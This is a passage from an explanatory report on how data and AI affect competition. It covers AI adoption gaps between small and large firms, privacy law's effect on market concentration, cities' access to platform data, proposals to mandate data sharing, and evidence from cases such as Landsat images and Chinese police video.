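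Hagiu and Wright think an ordinary network effect is more likely than a data network effect to make ChatGPT dominant. In January 2024, OpenAI opened the GPT Store, where outside developers offer versions of ChatGPT for particular tasks. More users would attract more developers, whose products would attract more users, as happened with Apple's App Store. A rival given all of OpenAI's chat logs would still have to persuade those developers to build for a service with fewer users.

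## How are small firms and cities left out?

Most businesses, such as shoe shops, roofers and bookkeepers, care less about building chatbots or search engines than about using AI as well as their larger competitors do. City governments regulate streets and housing, but companies such as Uber and Airbnb often know more than the cities do about how people use those streets and homes.

### Who uses AI

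Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys firms with at least ten workers every year. The Brussels Times' *EU SMEs climb in 2025, but AI adoption exposes a stark divide* (2026) reports Eurostat's latest EU-wide figures by firm size. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, gives the Bulgarian figures. *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), a release from Latvia's statistical office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, gives the Latvian figures.

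| Share of firms using AI | Small (10–49 workers) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2025 | 17.0% | 30.4% | 55.0% |
| Bulgaria, 2025 | 7.2% | 13.3% | 26.2% |
| Latvia, 2026 | 15.3% | 28.8% | 62.9% |

Large firms in the EU are about three times as likely as small ones to use AI. *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms lag in every country studied. Location also matters a lot, since a large Bulgarian firm is less likely to use AI than the average medium-sized firm in the EU.

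The overall share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Part of the latest rise is due to Eurostat widening its definition of AI in 2025. In Germany, the share rose from 26% to 37% in the year to 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

The gap looks smaller in the United States, where the official survey also covers the smallest firms and asks whether a business used AI for any purpose in the past two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of firms with at least 250 employees had done so, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. Between December 2025 and May 2026, use grew among firms with 20 or more employees but did not change significantly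 among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size* charts the same survey and shows a similar gap in August.

These surveys count a firm that occasionally uses AI to write an advertisement the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 57% of American firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. They also found that employees sometimes use AI for their work when their firm has not adopted it, so official figures may miss some use in small firms.

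### Data, staff, money or customers?

A small firm may lack data, people who know how to use it, money, or enough customers to make the effort worthwhile. Opening up data would help only with the first.

Eurostat asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it to give their reasons. In 2025, 70% of them said they lacked expertise, according to the AI Council at BCCI. About 54% were unsure of the legal consequences, 53% worried about breaching data protection rules, and only 18% thought AI would not be useful to them.

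Firms cite a lack of data less often than a lack of expertise. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports the answers for medium and large firms as a share of all firms of that size.

| Reason for not using AI | Medium firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
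| Lack of suitable data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible equipment or software | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |

The columns are surprisingly similar, given that 70% of medium firms and only 45% of large ones don't use AI. Dividing by those shares implies that about 9% of medium non-users and 15% of large ones blame a lack of data. More large firms have probably looked into AI closely enough to find out what data they would need, so the higher share doesn't mean that they have less data.

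The survey also leaves out most of the firms that don't use AI, which have never considered it and so can hardly say what is stopping them. About 20% of EU firms use AI and another 11% have considered it, so the remaining 69% have never considered it. In Austria, the share was 77% of firms without AI, according to Statistik Austria (2026).

Firms can use AI for many tasks without having data of their own. A roofer who wants help writing quotes, for example, can use a tool that its developer has already trained. In a survey of German workplaces by the IAB (2026), an employment research institute, 90% of those using generative AI relied on generally available tools. Only 16% used purchased models trained further on their own data, and 6% developed their own models. (Workplaces could give more than one answer.)

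Having few customers can hold a firm back even if it has the data. Suppose an AI system costs €20,000 a year to run and cuts a firm's other costs by 1%. A firm that spends €10 million a year saves €100,000, but one that spends €1 million saves only €10,000 and is better off without the system. In the German news experiment described earlier, automating a homepage also paid off only for sites with a large audience.

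Small firms depend more than large ones on platforms' data to find customers online. In the experiments at Meta and Alibaba, small advertisers and sellers lost more than large ones when the platform stopped using personal data. They don't control these data, however. An online shop that leaves Alibaba keeps its own sales records but loses the use of Alibaba's data on who might buy from it next.

### AI investment and the growth of large firms

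If AI helps large firms more than small ones, it could increase the large firms' lead even where no data network effect exists. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) studied this for publicly listed American companies between 2010 and 2018. Companies rarely publish what they spend on AI, so the researchers counted each company's AI workers instead.

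The researchers identified skills closely related to AI by measuring how often each skill in 180 million job advertisements appeared alongside machine learning, computer vision or natural language processing. They then looked for those skills in a database of job histories covering 535 million people, and measured a firm's investment in AI as the increase in the share of its employees who had them.

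Firms that invested more grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in investment (a measure of how much firms typically differ) was associated with 19.5% higher sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value over the eight years. The growth came two to three years after the investment. Babina and colleagues attribute the growth to new products, because these firms obtained more trademarks and product patents but did not become more productive.

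Successful firms might simply have more money to spend on AI. To address this, Babina and colleagues looked at firms that had long hired from universities strong in AI research. When commercial interest in AI took off after 2012, these firms could recruit AI specialists more easily, for reasons that had little to do with how well they were doing. They also grew faster, which makes it more likely that AI caused some of the growth.

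The link between AI and growth was much stronger among firms that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues think this is because large firms have more data, which is plausible. But the study is better evidence that AI favoured large firms than that data were the reason, because large firms differ from small ones in many other ways. Investment in AI also grew faster at firms with more cash, and the university result suggests that access to trained people was a serious constraint.

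Even the smaller firms in this study were listed companies, so it offers little evidence about family businesses. The period it covers also ends four years before ChatGPT was released. Before ChatGPT, firms that wanted AI usually had to hire specialists, but now they can pay for a subscription. This should help small firms catch up, though the latest surveys still show a wide gap.

### Does privacy law favour large firms?

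Privacy law limits what large firms can do with personal data, but it may hurt their smaller competitors more. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on May 25, 2018. It requires firms to limit the personal data they process and allows fines of up to 4% of their worldwide revenue.

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to place advertisements, host videos or count visitors, and these suppliers often receive data on the sites' users. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France. On each visit, they recorded which suppliers the site's pages contacted.

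One week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Google and Facebook account for this increase. Among the other suppliers, concentration fell by about 6%.

Websites may have kept Google because its services were better or because it seemed less likely to break the law. Users' choices don't seem to explain the rise in concentration, which was about as large on sites that did not ask for consent. Concentration rose far more among suppliers that handle personal data than among those that probably don't, so personal data probably became more concentrated too, even though websites were sharing it with fewer companies.

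Concentration was still very low after the 17% increase. Johnson and colleagues measured it with an index that would reach 10,000 if one supplier served every website, and it rose from about 146 to 171. These figures are low partly because the index counts all kinds of suppliers together and ignores how much each one earns. Johnson and colleagues also did not observe prices, so they cannot say whether websites paid more.

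By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to their levels before the law. In advertising, however, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers, and concentration was 6.3% higher, down from a peak of 25.3%.

The rebound is hard to interpret. Websites' use of suppliers had been growing for years, so without the law it might have risen above its old level by December. Regulators did little to enforce the law at first and did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. Stricter enforcement might have made the effect last longer, or might have fallen mainly on Google and Facebook.

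*European privacy law and global markets for data* followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that market concentration increased. Most suppliers lost market share, while Google gained. Websites with mainly non-European audiences also began using fewer suppliers, although the law did not apply to them.

Lawmakers can try to make such rules easier on small firms. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, many violations carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The AI Council at BCCI explains that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. But a lower cap on fines doesn't reduce the cost of working out what the law requires, which a small firm has to spread over fewer sales.

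### What platforms know about cities

City governments used to get most of their information about transport and housing from their own records, such as taxi licences, hotel permits and engineers' counts of cars at junctions. Ride-hailing and rental apps produce much better records as a by-product of doing business. Uber needs the locations of passengers and drivers to match them, and Airbnb needs the address, dates and price to take a booking.

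A city wants these data to find out whether scooters are blocking pavements or landlords are turning flats into hotels, not to run a competing service.

A city may know little about the ride-hailing traffic on its own streets. In San Francisco, ride-hailing is regulated by a California state commission, which did not share the companies' trip reports with the city. In 2017, the county's transportation authority had to estimate the traffic from data that Northeastern University researchers had collected by querying the Uber and Lyft apps. It estimated about 170,000 trips on a typical weekday, or 15% of all car trips within the city.

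New York had more power because it licensed the cars itself. When Uber refused to hand over trip records in January 2015, the city's taxi commission suspended five of the company's six bases. Uber later supplied the records, and in 2018 the city used trip data to set a minimum pay rate for drivers.

### Scooters in Los Angeles

Los Angeles required companies to share trip data to get a permit to put scooters on its streets. In 2018, its transportation department published the Mobility Data Specification, a common format in which companies report, almost immediately, where and when each trip starts and ends. The records do not include riders' names. The city wanted the data to enforce limits on the number of scooters, keep scooters off certain streets and check that poorer areas were getting a fair share.

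Uber, which owned the scooter company Jump, objected that such precise records could reveal where individuals live, work or see a doctor, and offered less detailed data instead. The city suspended Jump's permit in late 2019, and Jump sued in March 2020. Two months later Uber transferred Jump to its rival Lime, and no court ruled on the merits of Jump's challenge.

A scooter rider, Justin Sanchez, brought a separate case with the support of civil liberties groups. He argued that collecting the records was an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. In May 2022, a US federal appeals court ruled against him in *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation*. It reasoned that riders knowingly give their location to the scooter company and so cannot expect it to stay private. It also said the scooter data differed from mobile phone records, which track one person's movements everywhere,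 because many people ride the same scooter.

The city therefore kept its data, and more than 100 other cities have adopted the format, which a non-profit foundation now maintains. The ruling allowed Los Angeles to collect the records but did not decide whether the privacy risk was worth taking. Uber had a commercial interest in objecting on privacy grounds, but the risk is real. In 2014, New York released records of taxi trips with the taxis' licence numbers disguised so poorly that a programmer quickly recovered them. Others then used photographs of celebrities getting into taxis to identify their trips in the data.

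Companies also argue that trip data are trade secrets. Uber and Lyft gave Seattle quarterly reports on the number of rides in each zip code, and in 2016 a member of the public asked to see them. The companies went to court to block the release, since anything the city made public would also reach their competitors. In 2018 Washington State's supreme court accepted that the reports could be trade secrets, but held that this alone was not enough to withhold them, and sent the case back to a lower court. A company may therefore have good reason to worry about giving data to a city even if it trusts the city's staff.

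### Short-term rentals

Cities have found it harder to get data on short-term rentals, partly because rental websites don't need street parking permits that a city could make conditional on sharing data. In 2018, New York passed a law requiring platforms to report the name and address of every host each month. Airbnb and a competitor, HomeAway, sued. In January 2019, a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect, finding that it likely violated the companies' own Fourth Amendment rights. A Fourth Amendment claim by scooter riders in Los Angeles failed because the court treated the records as information the riders had already given to the companies.

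In a 2020 settlement with New York, Airbnb agreed to report on some listings every quarter. The city then changed its approach, and since September 2023 it has required hosts to register and barred platforms from processing bookings for those who haven't. Short-term listings fell sharply. Registration gave the city most of the information it wanted and put the burden of proof on the host.

In Europe, the main obstacle for cities was that Airbnb has its European headquarters in Ireland. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that Airbnb is an online service, and under EU law online services are mostly subject to the rules of their home country. That made it difficult for Paris or Amsterdam to impose their own duties on Airbnb. From 2020, Airbnb and three other platforms voluntarily gave Eurostat data for its tourism statistics, but inspectors cannot use totals for an area to identify which flats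 are being rented out against the rules. In 2022, the same court allowed the Brussels region to demand details of hosts for tax purposes.

The EU then passed a law specifically on rental data, Regulation 2024/1028, which has applied since May 20, 2026. It works together with local registration schemes:

1. A host registers online and receives a number, which has to appear in the listing.
2. The platform carries out random checks on these numbers.
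3. Every month, it reports the address of each unit, its registration number, and how many nights and guests it was booked for. Small platforms report every quarter.
4. The reports go to a single national entry point, where the responsible authorities can get them.

This is much more useful to a city than the earlier statistics, because the city can compare the nights each flat is rented with the legal limit. It also answers part of the privacy objection, since only authorities with a legal reason can see the identifiable records. Airbnb welcomed the law, which replaces many different local demands with one format. However, platforms only have to report on places that have a registration scheme, and the law doesn't specify how many rentals a city should allow.

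### Contracts and bargaining power

Barcelona tried to avoid such disputes by asking for data at the start. Under Francesca Bria, its chief technology officer from 2016, the city added contract clauses that gave it ownership of the data suppliers collected while providing a public service. Vodafone, a telecommunications supplier, had to hand over data every month in machine-readable form. Bria said that suppliers had previously kept such data for their own benefit.

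This is cheap, and any city can copy the wording, but it works only on companies that want city contracts. Barcelona had no contract with Airbnb and used its power to impose fines instead. It fined the company €600,000 in 2016 for advertising unlicensed flats, and in 2018 Airbnb agreed to give the city details of its hosts.

A small town could hardly do the same. New York and Barcelona are among the most valuable markets for any rental platform, and they can afford lawyers and data analysts. About three-quarters of the roughly 19,500 incorporated towns and cities in the United States have fewer than 5,000 residents. If one of these small towns made an expensive demand, a scooter company could leave. The town might also have nobody to analyse any data it obtained.

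The Dutch algorithm register is similarly uneven, with dozens of entries from Amsterdam and none from many other municipalities.

Common standards help small cities more than large ones, because small cities can use them without having to negotiate or design anything themselves. A town can require scooter companies to use the format that Los Angeles developed, and the EU's rental law gives a village with a registration scheme the same reports as Paris. Small cities still lack staff to analyze the data. Several companies sell software that turns scooter data into maps, which saves a town from hiring an analyst but makes it dependent on another private supplier.

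### Where the AI jobs are

AI work is concentrated in a few places. Mark Muro and Sifan Liu of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, compared US metropolitan areas in 2021 by their AI research, patents, jobs and companies. San Francisco and San Jose had about a quarter of the country's AI activity, and together with 13 other areas they had about two-thirds. Most of the areas, 261 of 384, had very little. These figures predate ChatGPT, so the shares may have changed.

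Small firms and cities are left out more because they lack skilled workers than because they lack data. Data are easy to move, so a firm doesn't need to be near the people who generate them. Uber collects trip records in Los Angeles, Paris and hundreds of other cities, but has its headquarters in San Francisco. Specialists are harder to move, and they tend to go where they can choose among several employers. Babina and colleagues found that hiring of people with AI skills grew faster in areas with higher wages and a better-educated workforce, and that firms with ties to strong universities had an advantage in recruiting them.

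This evidence isn't conclusive, because investors and established technology firms are in the same places as the skilled workers. Nobody has tested what would happen if a city received a large amount of data but no new specialists. But San Francisco's government had to estimate the number of Uber trips on its streets, even though it was surrounded by the world's largest cluster of AI talent.

AI use is more widespread than AI development, but it also depends on the local economy. According to data.europa.eu, more than 60% of EU firms in information and communication use AI, compared with generally less than 12% in construction, transport, and hotels and restaurants. A seaside town whose main employers are hotels and builders will therefore use less AI than a university city, even if its firms are no smaller.

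## Why might opening data and algorithms help, and what could go wrong?

The economic case for openness starts from the fact that data are nonrival, meaning many firms can use the same data at once. When a firm keeps its data secret, society loses whatever other firms would have done with them. Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that helps doctors diagnose skin cancer. If each hospital trains the software only on images of its own patients, every version is likely to be worse than one trained on images from the whole country.

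The argument about competition builds on this. If an incumbent leads because only it has certain data, giving rivals copies removes the lead. Firms then have to compete on what they can do with the data, which favours those with better ideas. This argument is more fragile, because it assumes that rivals trail because they lack data.

### Why firms hoard data

A firm could earn money by selling its data for those other uses, but it may fear that a buyer will displace it. Jones and Tonetti illustrate this risk with a model economy in which a firm that sold all its data would survive only five years on average.

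| Who controls the data | Share of a firm's data that other firms use | Well-being, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal planner | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers, who may sell them | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms, which may sell them | 13% | 92.5% |
| Firms, which may not sell them | 0% | 39.6% |

The planner stops at 56% because people in the model also value their privacy. The numbers are only illustrative, and the model probably exaggerates the harm from banning data sales, because it treats every firm's data as equally useful to all the others. Its explanation of why firms hoard data is more convincing than its estimate of how much they hoard. Firms in the model sell much more data when buyers pose little threat to them, which suggests that the data they keep secret are often those that would help a competitor most.

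Jones and Tonetti would let consumers own their data and sell it to anyone, but not sell one firm exclusive rights. Few people would probably take the trouble. Prüfer argues in *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets* that data portability has this problem because one more person's records barely improve a service that already has millions, so nobody gains much by moving their own. Payment might help, but only if it were large enough to justify the effort.

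### A duty that grows with market share

Mayer-Schönberger, in *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, would instead require large firms to share data. He argues that new ideas used to keep such firms in check because anyone could have one, but that machine learning now lets the firms with the most data innovate fastest. Under his "progressive data-sharing mandate", a company above a certain market share, such as 10%, would have to give every competitor part of the data it uses for machine learning. That part would increase with the company's market share.

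The company would remove personal details and select the records at random to stop either side choosing the ones that suited it. Competitors would get different samples, so their systems would differ too. Mayer-Schönberger sees this as protection against a hidden error in a recommendation system that everyone uses. Large firms would also receive data. If two firms had 30% and 40% of a market, each would get part of the other's data.

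Prüfer calls the sliding scale ingenious but expects it to be hard to enforce. A regulator would need precise, up-to-date market shares. It would also have to check that a company told to share 40% of its data had handed over a representative 40%. He suggests a simpler rule, under which a firm must share its data if it is among the three largest in its market and serves at least 20% of users. In US web search between 2003 and 2010, this rule would have covered Google throughout, Yahoo until 2008, and Microsoft's MSN only in 2004.

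The idea of compulsory sharing quickly reached German politics. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Unlocking innovation through data access*, the Social Democratic Party commissioned Mayer-Schönberger and the economist Justus Haucap in 2018 to develop a "Data for All" law. Its leader, Andrea Nahles, championed the proposal, and the party adopted it at its 2019 conference. Mayer-Schönberger also sat on the council that advised Angela Merkel's government on digital policy. The government published a data strategy in January 2021, and an amendment to the German Competition Act then created legal grounds for requiring dominant firms to give access to data.

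The Oxford Internet Institute, where Mayer-Schönberger works, credits him with influencing both measures as well as the EU's Digital Markets Act. Prüfer and Schottmüller say their proposal also influenced the European Commission, and a foundation close to the SPD published Prüfer's study. Neither the German nor the EU law made the duty grow with market share.

### Data and algorithms need each other

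A search engine's ranking code would be of little use to a rival without click records to learn from, and data alone can be just as useless. Mayer-Schönberger's 2025 article, *Why Data Should Be Shared*, cites surveys showing that at least 80% of the data collected worldwide is never used. He sees this as a reason to let others try to use it. It could equally mean that most organisations lack the skills, computing power or motive to use the data they already have, in which case more data would not help them.

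Colla Rizzi finds that data and algorithms are complements when both are scarce, which suggests that a small entrant would gain most from getting both. Prüfer nonetheless wants to open only the data. Better algorithms take costly research, and firms will do less of it if they expect to give away the results. He argues that records of what users do are an almost free by-product of running a service, so firms will keep collecting them even if they must share them.

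Opening existing algorithms does less harm to research, as long as firms believe it won't happen again. In the 1950s, an antitrust settlement required AT&T, the American telephone company, to let other US firms use its transistor patents for free. Mayer-Schoenberger credits this with helping to start Silicon Valley. Because patents protect ideas, the case is a better precedent for opening algorithms than for opening data.

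### Would firms compete less hard?

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant that expects to receive the incumbent's data has less reason to sell below cost to attract customers. It therefore offers smaller discounts, and the incumbent can charge more until the data arrive.

In the earlier example, learning adds 0 to a product's value at first, 6 after one period of sales and 10 from then on, and the discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the incumbent has finished learning, the entrant has no data, and a regulator will make the incumbent share its data at the end of the first period. The table shows customers' total benefit over all periods, beyond what they would get from the incumbent's product if it were sold at cost and had learned nothing.

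| Entrant's standalone advantage per period | Without sharing | With sharing | Change for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.0 | 90.5 | +76.5 |
| 1.0 | 64.0 | 91.0 | +27.0 |
| 1.3 | 94.0 | 91.3 | −2.7 |
| 2.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | −8.0 |
| 10.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |

Sharing the incumbent's data helps customers if the entrant's advantage is below about 1.27 and hurts them if it is between 1.27 and 10. Without sharing, the entrant needs an advantage of 1.36 to win, so customers lose only when the entrant could have won, or come close to winning, without the data. Hagiu and Wright also show that sharing never reduces total value, which includes the firms' profits. Customers gain most when the entrant is weakest, which is fairly reassuring for a regulator.

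Prüfer and Schottmüller reach the opposite result about effort. Prices are fixed in their model, so sharing data cannot reduce discounts. Sharing removes the data term from the cost of innovation, so each firm pays only γx²/2, as if it had served the whole market itself.

Suppose α is 0.5, γ is 1 and firms look only one period ahead. Without sharing, a firm with 40% of the market would raise its quality by 0.2 when its turn came, and a firm with 60% would raise it by 0.3. With sharing, either would raise it by 0.5. The leader also innovates more because it gains the smaller firm's data. A lead in data no longer makes the market tip. Society may still lose because two firms pay for similar research, but Prüfer and Schottmüller's simulations suggest that the benefits outweigh this cost when data matter a lot for innovation.

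Prüfer and Schottmüller's result is more relevant to free services, but even a free search engine may pay to attract users. Google, for example, pays to be the default search engine on other companies' devices. If sharing data made Google less willing to pay for those defaults, rivals would probably benefit.

In more recent models, firms choose both prices and innovation. *Digital Ecosystems and Data Regulation* (Rhodes, Zhou and Zhou, 2026) studies a large company with many products, each of which competes with a specialist. The company uses data from each product to improve the others. If it has to share these data for free, the specialists innovate more but also raise their prices. The large company innovates less and has less reason to keep its own prices low to collect data. Consumers gain only if the specialists are good enough at innovating.

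Paying the large company for its data can solve this problem, because each extra customer then increases its income from data. Rhodes and colleagues prove that some payment schemes would leave consumers better off than no regulation and still make the data worth buying. A regulator would have to find such a scheme without knowing how good each firm is at innovating.

Krämer and Shekhar (2025), in *Regulating Digital Platform Ecosystems Through Data Sharing and Data Siloing*, consider a firm that uses data from a market it dominates to compete in another. Data sharing again reduces this incumbent's innovation and increases its rival's. They find that the best policy is extensive sharing with no limits on how the incumbent combines data from its own services. The Digital Markets Act requires some sharing but also limits such combination unless users consent. Strict limits with little sharing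 can be worse than no regulation, because the limits reduce the amount of data available to share.

### Would rivals just copy?

A rival that can see what the leader does may imitate it and stop trying to do better. To prevent this, Prüfer would share only raw records of what users did, without the leader's analysis. Each recipient would then have to develop its own methods, which should give customers a wider choice of products.

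In search, raw records are hard to separate from analysis. A click means little without the list of results the user saw, so the raw search data that Prüfer describes include that list. The leader's algorithm produced that list, and a rival could train its own system to reproduce it. Mayer-Schönberger's random samples would limit such copying, because no rival would see the results for every query.

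The Chinese company's own search suggestions improved once it stopped showing the leader's, which is some cause for concern. But the company had bought finished suggestions, and Prüfer wants to exclude that kind of help. Some imitation is also good for users. A search engine like Cliqz, which promised more privacy than Google, might have kept more users if it could have copied decent answers to rare queries.

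### Can personal data be shared safely?

People can still be identified from disguised data, as New York's release of taxi records showed. Prüfer proposes anonymising shared data, banning re-identification and appointing a trustee, such as a data protection authority, to hold the data. The trustee would train competitors' algorithms on the data and return them, so competitors would not see the records. A 2019 Finnish law set up a similar arrangement for health and social data. In *Governance of Data Sharing*, Graef and Prüfer (2021) suggest a European agency as one way to centralise investigations and enforcement.

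The records most useful to a competitor are often the most revealing. A small search engine most needs data on rare queries, such as one that only three people have entered, but these are also the most likely to identify someone. Links between one person's searches, which made Yahoo's data more useful, also make re-identification easier. A trustee would reduce this conflict by training algorithms on fuller records, but would not eliminate it, because a trained model can sometimes reproduce rare items from its training data.

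Leaving the data with one firm doesn't guarantee privacy either. In Jones and Tonetti's illustration, firms that own data use all of it themselves, more than consumers would choose, but sell little to others. Selling so little happens to protect privacy, a benefit worth about 3% of consumption, but the lost production is worth about 10%. These figures assume that sharing everything with every firm would be as bad for people as losing a tenth of their consumption, and someone who cares more about privacy would want less sharing.

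Besides the effects seen under the GDPR, privacy rules can favour an incumbent because they slow down firms that still need to learn from customers but hardly affect one that has already learned what it needs, as Hagiu and Wright point out.

Data about machines or the weather raise far fewer of these problems, and Mayer-Schönberger's 2025 article focuses mostly on nonpersonal data. This focus avoids much of the privacy objection, but it leaves out the click records that matter most in web search.

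### Would large firms gain most?

Large technology companies have the staff, computers and other data to make good use of almost anything that others release. Prüfer accepts that they gain more from additional data than small firms do, which is one reason he would make them share more. If the law requires only the leader to share, the leader gets no new data. This is a bigger problem for open data, such as maps and company registers, because the leader can download it too.

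Who gains most from open data depends on whether they replace private data or make them more useful. Suppose an incumbent has 100 million records and an entrant has one million, and their errors follow the earlier curve with an α of 0.3. The incumbent's error rate is 7.5 percentage points lower. If a government publishes ten million records of the same kind, the gap falls to about 2.4 points, because the entrant learns much more from them. But a complete list of addresses may be worth most to a company that can combine it with private data on the journeys of millions of drivers.

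Charging for open data, or restricting who may use it, usually hurts small firms more than large ones. A large company can afford the fee and has lawyers to negotiate the licence. If the terms are unsuitable, it can collect the data itself, as Google did with British addresses for Google Maps. A start-up can rarely do any of this.

Free or cheap licences for small firms help less than one might expect, because a start-up still has to work out whether it qualifies, whether the licence covers its product and what it will owe if it grows. Such licences also tend to forbid reselling the data, which rules out businesses that would clean or combine data for others. A start-up whose product needs four data sets has to comply with four licences, and their terms may conflict.

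This is a good argument against charging for public data, which taxpayers have usually paid for already. It is harder to apply to data from a private company, because Rhodes and colleagues find that payment can preserve the company's incentive to collect the data. A fee based on the recipient's revenue might be a reasonable compromise, since a start-up would pay very little at first, but only if the rules were simple enough to follow without a lawyer.

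### When the argument holds

Sharing data can reduce waste even if it brings in no competitors, as when a hospital uses another's images to improve its diagnoses. Sharing restores competition only if four conditions all hold at the same time. If an order to share data fails, the fix depends on which condition was missing. For example, lowering the price of the data might attract more recipients but would not persuade customers to switch.

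1. Data are the bottleneck. A rival that receives the leader's data and changes nothing else should improve noticeably. Prüfer suggests testing the reverse, by cutting off a service's access to user data in a randomised experiment and asking users whether the drop in quality made them reconsider their provider.

2. The shared data are the useful ones. The rival should improve almost as much with the records it actually receives as it would with the leader's full records. In web search, the comparison should focus on rare queries, since anonymisation is most likely to remove those.

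3. Recipients can use the data. Eligible firms should apply for the data and build them into products within a reasonable time. If few apply, researchers should ask whether the obstacle is the price, the terms, or a lack of skills and computing power.

4. Customers will switch. A rival whose product gets better should gain users, or at least force the leader to make a better offer. The experiment with Bing suggests that this condition largely fails for desktop search in the United States.

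## Has opened data brought in new competitors?

Opened data can lead to new products, new firms or a smaller market share for the leader. These outcomes are often confused, but one can easily occur without the others. If a city publishes its bus times, Google may add them to its maps, which gives travellers a better product but creates no new firm. If ten start-ups also build bus apps, the city has new firms, but Google's share falls only if people stop using its maps.

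Outside web search, the best evidence comes from four cases. It is strongest for new products and weakest for market share.

| Data | New products | New firms | Smaller share for the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, sold cheaply to anyone | Far more gold discoveries | No evidence | Yes: small firms' share of discoveries rose from about 10% to 25% |
| Police video in China, for contractors only | About 20% more commercial software | No evidence | No evidence |
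| London transport data, free to anyone | Over 600 apps, but no comparison group | Some, number unknown | No evidence |
| Bank records, shared at the customer's request | More loans from new lenders | More investment in start-ups | No evidence |

These studies test whether outsiders do more once they have the data, and none of them measured a data network effect. Outsiders must do more for open data to restore competition, but that alone is not enough.

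### Satellite images and gold

In 1972 NASA, the US space agency, launched the first Landsat satellite to photograph the Earth's land surface. The images were close to open data, since a data centre in South Dakota sold them to anyone for about $10 to $50 each, without intellectual property restrictions. NASA had designed the programme mainly for agriculture, but geologists found that the images also revealed large faults in the Earth's crust, where minerals often occur.

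Nagaraj (2022) measured the effect of public satellite images on gold exploration in *The Private Impact of Public Data*. An earlier version, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (2015), describes the method in more detail. The study divides the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each about 185 kilometres across and covered by a single image. Some blocks got a usable image years later than others because tape recorders on the satellites wore out and clouds hid the ground. NASA also kept its mission planners away from exploration companies, so the timing probably had little to do with where people expected to find gold.

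Nagaraj used discoveries from 1950 to 1990 to compare blocks that already had a clear image with blocks that did not, accounting for lasting differences between blocks and for worldwide changes such as the gold price. A clear image raised a block's yearly chance of a significant discovery by about 0.16 percentage points, nearly a doubling relative to the average of 0.19% over the whole period. The effect took about seven years to appear, a plausible time for a company to get from a map to a confirmed deposit.

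The industry divides exploration companies into juniors, which have little or no revenue and raise money from investors, and seniors, which mostly pay for exploration with income from the mines they run.

| | Chance of a discovery per block per year, before Landsat | Increase after a clear image |
|---|---|---|
| Small firms (juniors) | 0.008% | 0.04 percentage points |
| Large firms (seniors) | 0.069% | 0.12 percentage points |

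Large firms made three-quarters of the additional discoveries, but small firms had made so few before that their share of all discoveries more than doubled. Small firms probably gained share because many of them relied on public information, and Landsat gave them a partial substitute for the aerial surveys that large firms could already pay for.

The study cannot show which companies used the images, because the purchase records no longer exist. Some of the effect may come from companies moving their search from unmapped areas to mapped ones, in which case the total gain in gold was smaller than the comparison suggests. As a check, Nagaraj used how cloudy each area usually is to predict when it would get a clear image. The resulting estimate was so much larger that it is hard to believe, and Nagaraj concedes that the method may be unsuitable.

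Small firms did not gain everywhere. Nagaraj grouped regions by how mining executives rated their laws, taxes and property rights. In the best third, small firms gained more than twice as much as large ones, relative to each group's starting level. In the worst third, large firms gained a little and small firms made fewer discoveries than before. Nagaraj suspects that small firms left these regions for better-governed ones. The ratings date from 2014, several decades after the discoveries, so this result is only suggestive.

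Gold is also an unusually easy market for turning data into market share. A small company that finds gold can sell it at the same world price as the largest producer, without persuading buyers to leave a familiar brand. A search engine or bank that improves its product still has to win customers. The Landsat study is therefore good evidence that public data can help small firms catch up, but it doesn't test whether they can win customers from established firms, which seems to be the hardest step in search.

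### Police video in China

Chinese police forces collect enormous amounts of video from street cameras and hire private companies to analyse it. These companies can train facial-recognition software on the video and then reuse the data or the trained algorithm in commercial products, such as a system that tracks shoppers around a store.

Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied whether this happens. They compared two groups of firms that had all won police contracts. A government contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, so comparing firms with and without one would exaggerate the effect of data. The first contract came from an area with many high-resolution cameras per resident for 387 firms, and from an area with few for the other 532.

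Over the next three years, firms in the first group released about 1.9 more commercial software products than firms in the second, an increase of about 20% over their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government use, so police work did not crowd out commercial work. The two groups followed similar trends before the contracts, and the result held when Beraja and colleagues allowed for the firms' age, capital and earlier output.

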